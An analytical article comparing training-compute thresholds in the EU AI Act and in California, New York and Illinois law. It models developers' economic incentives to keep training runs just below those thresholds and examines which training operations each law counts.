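# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and developers' incentives to train around them

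## The thresholds and what they measure

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties only on developers of models whose training took more than a fixed amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26, ten times as much, in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The larger figure comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. A covered model is one to which a given law's duties apply.

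A developer may lawfully arrange its training so that the total computation stays below a threshold, which is avoidance; hiding a run that exceeded the threshold would be evasion. A developer may also stay below the threshold unintentionally, because better methods need less computation for the same result. Whether or not the developer intended it, a capable model can fall outside a law meant to cover such models. How easily that happens depends on what the threshold measures and on the legal consequences of crossing it.

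### Counting operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts what comes next. The training process then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. A single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip computes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's rating would be the car's speed.

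For a language model, two numbers give a good estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the work of relating tokens to one another across a long text. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for these N is the number of active parameters.

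Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25, FLOP. That is six times the European threshold and 60 per cent of the American one. The model would cross the European threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens and reach the American one after about 33 trillion.

Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can also calculate the total by multiplying the chips' theoretical speed by the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. Biden's order applied a separate reporting duty to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would need about a month.

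Both methods presuppose agreement on which operations belong in the total, and the laws do not all draw that boundary in the same place.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A legislature worried about dangerous capabilities would ideally measure them. But the EU's legislators acknowledge in Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. They needed a measure they could use before then, and chose training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

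A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, because it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data in advance. This means laws can apply before a model is finished. Biden's order required companies to report planned training as well as finished models. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after it becomes known that a model will cross the threshold. In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started a training run in which it intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold. But the predictability that makes compute useful to lawmakers also makes avoidance practical, because a developer can plan a run to stay below a threshold.

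The number is also easy to obtain. N and D are in the developer's own records, whereas a serious test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and time. The California Legislature evidently valued this ease, since its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to aim for ones that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. And because a very large run costs many millions of dollars, a high threshold spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

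Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to capability. The best evidence for this comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's error in predicting text it has not seen falls smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps are partly an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. This dispute matters less to regulators than it might seem, because many harms are also all-or-nothing.

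The relation between compute and capability weakens outside general-purpose language models. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with large language models. When researchers set a drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn to look for toxic molecules, it generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations will not catch systems like these. It also assumes that a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability over time, but improving methods keep changing that. The article concludes that a compute threshold should work as a filter that prompts closer examination, with some mechanism for updating it, which seems to be the most that the evidence supports.

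### Where the two figures came from

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy as a stopgap. Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which developers would have to report on their models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. No known model had reached 10^26, which was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so the order was aimed at the next generation of systems.

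The EU threshold was at the level of the largest models at the time. When the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were both above 10^25, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters anyone can download, soon followed.

Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that neither definition has a strong technical basis. This is largely right, if a technical basis means evidence that danger begins at a particular number of operations. The figures reflect the training compute of the leading models at the time. The EU set its threshold low enough to include those models, while the White House set its threshold just above them. The drafters treated both figures as provisional. The European preamble refers to an "initial threshold", and the American order set its number only until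 a better definition arrived.

No model exceeded the 10^26 threshold when it was first set. The largest models now do, though many capable ones remain below it. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and at that rate the largest models go from the lower threshold to the higher one in about a year and a half. According to Maldonado, the first model above 10^26 was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. California enacted its law seven months later with the figure unchanged. Illinois followed in July 2026, and the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that its figure mirrors the one in Biden's order. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceeded it by then.

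### The laws side by side

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, was the most demanding of the American texts. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, the bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. To be covered, a training run had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market rates for cloud computing. The two thresholds are equivalent when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once computing becomes cheaper than that, a developer can exceed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million without being covered, so the cost condition would have raised the effective compute threshold year by year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September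 2024.

Its successor, SB 53, dropped the price condition and most of the heavier duties, and focuses on disclosure. New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed a $100 million cost floor like the one in SB 1047. The definitions of a frontier model in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) match California's almost word for word. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

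Article 51 of the AI Act contains the EU's rule for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The current wording, consolidated in July 2026, is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | Further conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked January 2025 | Interim figures, pending a definition from the Secretary of Commerce | Report to the federal government on training plans, security, possession of the trained model and results of adversarial testing |
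| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Vetoed September 2024 | Cost above $100 million, or above $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, means of shutdown, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | General-purpose "foundation" models; more duties above $500 million in revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments |
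| RAISE Act (New York, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As SB 53; model developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research exempt | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | As SB 53 | As New York. Large: also a yearly independent audit |
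| AI Act, Article 51 (EU, 2024) | 10^25, as a presumption | In force; duties apply since August 2025 | Provider can contest; Commission can designate models below the line | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |

The United States has no federal compute threshold. A bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would adopt the states' definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 executive order instead calls for classified tests of a model's abilities in cyber operations to determine whether the model qualifies for the order's framework.

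### A presumption in Europe, a definition in America

The tenfold gap between the figures is easy to see, but the difference in their legal function probably matters more.

The state laws make the compute threshold part of the definition of a frontier model. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations therefore qualifies even if it performs worse than one trained with 9.9 × 10^25, which does not. No official can classify a model below the threshold as a frontier model, and the act gives developers no procedure for contesting the classification of a model above it. The Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition. The California Legislature encouraged, but did not require, reports of incidents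 involving models below the threshold. Once a company counts as a frontier developer because of one large model, however, the act protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, including the smaller ones.

Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which Recital 111 explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 creates a presumption that a model has them. The provider must then notify the Commission and may include arguments against the classification. The Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that such arguments must rest on what the model can do. The provider of a model at 2 × 10^25 should find the case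 easier to make as the most advanced models improve, because its model is compared with them.

The capability condition also applies to models with a compute total below 10^25, at least on the wording of the article. The official summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page accordingly describes a duty to notify when a model meets either the compute threshold or the capability condition. The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria are in an annex to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces. They include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new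 evidence.

So in Europe, crossing the threshold mostly changes who has to make the case. Above 10^25, the provider must show that its model is not among the most capable. Below it, unless the provider comes forward, the Commission has to notice the model and justify designating it. Staying below the threshold still helps a developer, particularly if the Commission is slow or reluctant to designate, but it gives less protection than under the American statutes. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation.

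### The revenue test

SB 53 places more requirements on a developer above the compute threshold if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a high-revenue parent cannot avoid the test by giving the training run to a subsidiary with no sales.

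Every frontier developer, whatever its income, must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, covering basics such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and comply with whistleblower protections. The more expensive duties apply only to large developers. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency report. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

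The civil penalty in SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations also has duties under the law, but it faces no fine under that clause for neglecting them. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

New York originally identified its large developers by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the March 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois uses the same revenue test.

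In all three states, a company that has never begun a training run above 10^26 is not a frontier developer and has no obligations under these laws, even if it has billions of dollars in sales.

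## When it pays a developer to stay below a threshold

Under the American state laws, a developer's duties begin all at once at the compute threshold. Economists call such a point a notch, because a small increase in compute brings a jump in cost. A developer that wants to train a model above the notch can pay that cost or avoid it by training a smaller model. Which choice is cheaper depends mainly on how far above the threshold the developer wanted to go.

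### The cost of shrinking a run

Suppose that a training run of C operations brings a developer, before any legal costs, a profit of

v ln C − cC

Here c is the price of one operation, ln is the natural logarithm and v is a sum of money that scales the developer's earnings from a better model. The logarithm gives compute diminishing returns, because each doubling adds the same amount to earnings, about 0.69v, but costs twice as much as the doubling before it. If C exceeds the threshold T, the developer also pays a fixed compliance cost K.

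With no threshold, the developer would keep adding compute until the last operation earned only what it cost. The last operation earns v/C and costs c, so the preferred run is C* = v/c. This makes v equal to cC*, the cost of the preferred run.

Now suppose that C* lies above T. A developer that wants to avoid K should shrink its run to T and no further, since profit rises with compute all the way up to C*. Its earnings fall by v ln(C*/T), and it saves v(1 − T/C*) on computing. The net loss is the difference between the two:

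loss from shrinking = v(ln(C*/T) − 1 + T/C*)

Shrinking the run pays when this loss is smaller than K. The table applies the formula to a preferred run that costs $100 million. All figures are illustrative.

| Preferred run | Earnings given up | Computing saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1T | $9.5 million | $9.1 million | $0.4 million |
| 1.4T | $33.6 million | $28.6 million | $5.1 million |
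| 2T | $69.3 million | $50.0 million | $19.3 million |
| 5T | $160.9 million | $80.0 million | $80.9 million |
| 10T | $230.3 million | $90.0 million | $140.3 million |

If compliance costs $5 million, a developer gains by shrinking its training run to stay below the threshold when the run it would prefer uses up to about 1.4 times the threshold. If compliance costs $20 million, that limit rises to about twice the threshold. A developer that wanted to train at ten times the threshold would lose about $140 million by shrinking, far more than any plausible compliance cost.

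A developer loses almost nothing by making a small cut to its preferred run, because the last operations earn barely more than they cost. Deeper cuts remove operations that earn much more than they cost. For small cuts, the loss is roughly v/2 times the square of the fraction cut. Cutting a run by 10 per cent therefore loses the developer about half a per cent of the run's price, and cutting it by 20 per cent loses about four times as much. A compliance cost of only 1 per cent of the run's price is enough to justify cutting the run by about 13 per cent.

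The logarithmic assumption probably understates the loss for companies competing to have the best model. If most customers choose the best model, a slightly weaker one may earn far less, so even a small cut in training compute becomes expensive.

### Published estimates of compliance cost

The few published estimates of K are rough. The most detailed comes from The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, whose *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models. That draft was the strictest text then under negotiation, not the Act as passed. The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for several months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The total came to about €1 million for a model at 10^25 operations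 and €1.4 million for one at 10^26, or 0.42 per cent and 0.07 per cent of the investment needed to build each model.

Those percentages are low partly because the investment includes chips, which a developer can reuse for later runs. The formula uses the cost of a single run, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts at around $100 million for 10^26 operations. If a euro is treated as a dollar, compliance costs about 1.4 per cent as much as a run at the American threshold, and a developer gains by shrinking its run if the size it would prefer is no more than about 1.2T. A run at the European threshold should cost roughly a tenth as much, but compliance costs only slightly less, so shrinking is worthwhile up to about 1.5T. The lower threshold therefore gives developers near it more reason to shrink their runs, even if the duties are the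 same.

The US government's estimate was much smaller. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules under Biden's order, which would have required quarterly notices and answers to follow-up questions within 30 days. The Federal Register notice (2024) estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents and counted between zero and 15 companies above the reporting thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Even at $200 an hour, avoiding that work would justify cutting a $100 million run by no more than 3 or 4 per cent.

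Official figures like this one may be too low. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance estimates notoriously unreliable and tries having language models act as compliance officers instead. For a California rule on risk assessments, two of the models projected 400 to 580 hours in the first year, against an official figure of 120. Guesses by language models are weak evidence, but few compliance officers would be surprised if an official estimate were off by a factor of three or four.

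The highest figures come from *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), which cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. The two figures cannot both apply to a large model, since 17 per cent of a $100 million training run is $17 million. The percentage presumably reflects much smaller projects.

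One or two million dollars per model therefore seems a reasonable guess for the direct cost of compliance. These estimates leave out some duties in the laws now in force, such as the yearly audit in Illinois. But even if the true cost at the American threshold were five times The Future Society's estimate, shrinking a training run would pay only if the developer's preferred run were below about 1.5T.

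### Costs that the formula leaves out

Delaying a release could cost a developer more than all the paperwork. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations would last four months at 10^25 operations and more than five at 10^26. If the developer does this work alongside its other preparations for release, it pays only the salaries. If the work holds up the release, a developer whose model would have earned $300 million in its first year loses about $25 million for each month of delay, assuming that customers go elsewhere rather than wait. Adding $25 million to K would make it worthwhile to shrink a $100 million run from as much as 2.2T. However, neither the AI Act nor the state laws require a developer to wait for official approval, so any delay would come from the developer's own testing and documentation.

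The drawbacks of disclosure are harder to estimate. A published safety framework binds the company and gives competitors some information about how it works. IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* explains that California can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Published risk assessments might also become evidence in a private lawsuit. Concern for reputation could encourage or discourage staying below the threshold. Some customers, such as banks, may prefer a supplier that accepts outside scrutiny, and others may see a compute total just under the threshold as a sign that the developer has something to avoid.

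In Europe, where the threshold is only a presumption, a developer cannot be sure how much it will save by training a smaller model. Suppose the Commission would apply the duties to the smaller model anyway with probability p and would exempt the larger one with probability q. Training the smaller model then saves (1 − p − q)K on average, which is only 70 per cent of K if p is 10 per cent and q is 20 per cent. A company also cannot escape the duties by refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet them. Meta refused, and METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that Meta must still show compliance by other means.

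A company that already has a covered model gains less from keeping the next one small, because it has already written its framework, hired its evaluators and set up its incident reporting. A second covered model therefore adds only part of K. The company's obligations for the first model also continue under SB 53 even if its later use of compute falls below the threshold, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. Compliance work overlaps between laws too, which reduces the cost of being subject to several at once. Reporting deadlines differ, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, but a company can build one reporting process around the shortest of them.

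The revenue test in the state laws removes most of the motive for smaller American companies to stay below a compute threshold, because K is close to zero for a start-up below the revenue line. In Europe, K could still be large relative to the start-up's budget.

Growth in training compute also limits the incentive to stay below a threshold. At recent rates, a developer's preferred training run might grow fourfold in a year, going from the threshold T to 1.4T in about three months and to 2T in six. The developer might keep one model below T, but it would soon want a run too large to be worth shrinking.

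The developers with the strongest motive are therefore well-established companies that have no covered model yet and want one slightly above the threshold. An example would be a large software or retail company that trains models for its own products on a slowly growing budget. The leading AI companies have a weaker motive because their largest runs are many times the European threshold, they are already subject to the duties, and a weaker model would cost them far more than compliance. An unprofitable start-up has little to avoid in the United States. Most developers never come near either threshold.

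### How firms and banks respond to other legal limits

Economists who study similar notches in tax and labour law look for bunching, an excess of cases just below the notch and a shortage just above it. They plot the number of firms of each size and estimate what the plot would look like without the law, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the notch and extending it across the middle. The gap between the curve and the actual numbers measures the response. A firm at the upper edge of the shortage is indifferent between shrinking and complying, so economists can infer what the rules cost from its distance to the notch.

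French labour law provides one of the clearest cases of firms staying below a threshold. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of the payroll, form a health and safety committee, and share profits under a formal plan. Large-scale dismissals also become more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and bases its main results on manufacturers. It finds that firms cluster between about 46 and 49 employees, and that their number falls sharply at 50, with unusually few just above the limit. It estimates that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would.

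Their model separates a fixed cost from a cost that grows with every worker. A fixed cost produces a cluster of firms just below the limit and a shortage just above it, but barely changes the number of much larger firms. A cost per worker reduces the number of firms at every size above the limit, and they mainly found this second pattern. AI compliance costs look closer to the fixed kind, since an evaluation does not cost ten times as much for a model trained with ten times the compute. If so, the laws should affect the sizes of models near the threshold but have little effect on the largest ones.

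Under the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, American banks with more than $10 billion of assets gained a new consumer regulator, had to run yearly stress tests and could charge merchants only about half as much as before for debit-card payments. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared quarterly observations of banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion over roughly five years on either side of the reform. The share of observations below $10 billion rose from 48 per cent before the reform to 77 per cent afterwards. Banks just under the limit also became less likely to cross it and stay above for a year, which happened after 25 of 167 observations before the reform and 16 of 217 afterwards. There was no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, so a general change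 in banking is an unlikely explanation.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated the cost of the rules from the same kind of pattern. If r is the size the indifferent bank would have chosen, divided by the threshold, their formula for the cost as a share of profit is

1 − (1 + ln r)/r

When r is near 1, this gives almost the same answer as the formula for training runs. The estimated cost was 0.41 per cent of a bank's yearly profit, and a bank with about $11 billion in assets would be indifferent between shrinking to the threshold and staying above it. Banks were giving up as much as 9 per cent of their assets to avoid a cost of less than half a per cent of their profits, as one would expect if small cuts in assets barely reduce profits.

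Alvero and colleagues also compared their result with surveys of banks. Banks put the cost at 1.8 per cent of profits in one survey and 9.9 per cent in another, and the researchers suspect that banks inflate such answers to win lighter rules. AI developers have the same reason to exaggerate, so their statements about K should be discounted somewhat.

Changes in the rules provide even better evidence that banks were responding to the law rather than to round numbers. After Congress relaxed parts of Dodd-Frank in 2018, the estimated cost at the $10 billion threshold fell by about half, and the cost at the $50 billion threshold almost disappeared. Siedlarek and Wang, in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, also found less bunching below $50 billion after regulators replaced that threshold in 2019 with several smaller steps.

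This method is hard to apply to AI. Garicano and colleagues could count about 200,000 manufacturers, but few models are near either compute threshold, and many developers do not publish their training compute totals. Garicano and colleagues also show that with large errors in measured size, the French bunching would barely be visible. Outside estimates of training compute contain errors of this kind, so it is hard to tell whether AI models bunch.

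### Nvidia's export chips

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has already adapted its products to a numerical limit on hardware. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of chips that combined high arithmetic speed with the capacity to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100, followed in 2023.

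The department dropped the data-exchange condition in October 2023, which brought both chips under the restrictions. Nvidia then designed the H20. It had roughly 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but could read its memory faster, which made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

Nvidia had a stronger motive than most model developers, because it could lose the whole Chinese market if a chip exceeded the limit. This helps explain why it accepted such a deep cut in arithmetic speed for the H20. The A800 is closer to the ordinary case, where Nvidia reduced only the feature its customers would miss least. Developers have reason to respond to a compute threshold in the same way, since it limits only one input to a model's capability.

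### Lawful routes below the line

All the chips were legal when Nvidia designed them, and a training run that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations is legal too. Concealing a larger run is evasion. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes such concealment as very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

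Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a rule while working against its intent. In one of their examples, seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which is unsurprising because the Act's duties were only starting to apply.

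By this standard, a developer that trains a smaller, weaker model does not undermine the purpose of a compute threshold. Lawmakers meant to exempt such models, and if compute is a fair guide to danger, they may welcome the result. Liberty Street Economics raises the same possibility for banks, where rules that discourage size could reduce the risk from institutions that are too big to fail. A developer does undermine the law's purpose when it stays below the threshold but still gets the capability of a larger run.

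Whether a threshold encourages developers to get more capability from less compute depends on the technique. A training method that doubles the value of every operation is worth using both above and below the threshold. In the formula, it adds the same amount to earnings in both cases, so the loss from shrinking a training run to stay below the threshold doesn't change. The threshold therefore gives developers no extra reason to adopt the method, although more capable models will fall below the threshold once they have it.

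Instead of shrinking a run, a developer can replace computation that the law counts with computation that it does not. Take again the developer that wants a $100 million run at ten times the threshold and would lose $140 million by shrinking it. Suppose it can buy uncounted operations at the same price, each 80 per cent as useful as a counted one. Its best plan is then to train up to the threshold and buy uncounted operations for the rest, which reduces its loss to about $20 million. If the uncounted operations are only half as useful, the loss is about $59 million. These figures are also illustrative, but they show how a gap in the counting rules could give developers a motive to stay below the threshold even if they would never simply shrink a run.

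Pistillo and Villalobos group the techniques that could open such gaps into four categories. The first is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on selected data. The second is model reuse, which includes distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one, and two related methods that use trained models to speed up the training of others. The third is model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. The fourth is inference compute, in which a developer trains a smaller model and uses more computation each time the model runs. These categories don't cover every technique. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention compression and scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks, as ways to get more from a trained model.

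## Which operations count: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and later changes

A developer can use fine-tuning to stay below a compute threshold only if the law leaves fine-tuning out of the total. Developers do a great deal of training after a model's first large run, some of it after release, and laws differ in how they treat it.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first large run, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. It can then continue a passage plausibly but follows instructions poorly. During fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on selected examples, such as questions paired with good answers. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the scoring system can check the result. Where no simple check exists,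 developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both forms of post-training, and a developer may use either again when updating a released model.

Pistillo and Villalobos explain that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in their amount, data and effects. The arithmetic is therefore no reason to count one and not the other. Reinforcement learning is harder to count, because the model has to write answers before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on only the best ten, writing takes 200 units of computation and learning takes 60. If the law counted only the operations that adjust the model, the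 developer would record 60 of the 260 units.

### What the American texts count

Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether its compute threshold counted fine-tuning, and Pistillo and Villalobos consider the point unclear. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI reads the order as adding pre-training and post-training compute together. That seems the more natural reading, since fine-tuning is a form of training, but the order's revocation left the question unsettled.

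Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer with a model below the threshold could fine-tune it to make it more capable, since training a more capable replacement from scratch would cross the threshold and fine-tuning might not. They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they estimate that fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent of that compute produces a statistically significant improvement of about 2 per cent. This rule would give developers a second threshold to stay under. A developer could pre-train with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, add 14 per cent in fine-tuning, and have a model that took 1.13 × 10^26 operations but counted as 9.9 × 10^25. Counting all fine-tuning, however little, avoids this problem.

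California's vetoed SB 1047 gave fine-tuning its own limit. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The text in AGORA applies this limit only when the original model is already covered, so a company could have fine-tuned a smaller model as heavily as it liked without triggering it. Below the limit, the fine-tuned copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that such derivatives did not cause critical harm. (Read literally, the definition left out fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, which was probably a drafting mistake.)

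Under California's SB 53, a model's total training compute includes the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The nearly identical definitions in New York and Illinois should work the same way.

The running total carries over from one version to the next. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then makes three updates of 1.5 × 10^25 each, every one building on the last. The third update brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. If the developer instead makes each update from the original model, each updated version has a total of 7.5 × 10^25 and none is a frontier model. A developer close to the threshold therefore has some reason to go back to the original each time, although it would have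 to repeat any earlier training it wanted to keep.

SB 53 doesn't mention reward models or synthetic data (text that a model generates for use in training). The statute lists what the total "shall include", but that list need not be complete. A regulator could argue that training a reward model is part of the computing for reinforcement learning, and a developer could argue with about equal force that it is not.

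Once a model is over the threshold, later training can bring further duties. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version. Large developers set their own criteria for substantial modification in their published safety frameworks.

### The European counting rules

Recital 111 of the AI Act includes computation for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply the details. They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.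 The guidelines then deal with particular cases:

| Operations | In the total? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly adjusts the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new one starts from or combines | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
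| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
| Experiments that help only through what the researchers learn | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

Some of the exclusions are easy to defend. Counting every failed experiment, for example, would be laborious and would discourage research into more efficient training. The exclusion for public synthetic data is easier to abuse. The Commission excludes this data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text, but the wording also seems to let a developer generate data, publish it and leave the computation out of the total. Few developers are likely to do this only to lower their total, because they would be giving useful data to competitors. The exclusion for reward models covers training them, but the general rule still seems to count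 the operations spent running them during reinforcement learning.

The guidelines treat all later training by the provider, or on its behalf, as training of the same model, both before and after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that such training never creates a new model. A developer therefore cannot reset the total by renaming an update or hiring a contractor. If its first estimate is below the threshold, it must keep monitoring compute and notify the Commission if a later update will push the total over. Counting training after release goes further than Recital 111, which refers only to computation before deployment. A provider that crossed the threshold through an update after release might therefore have grounds to challenge the duty in court.

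### When another company does the training

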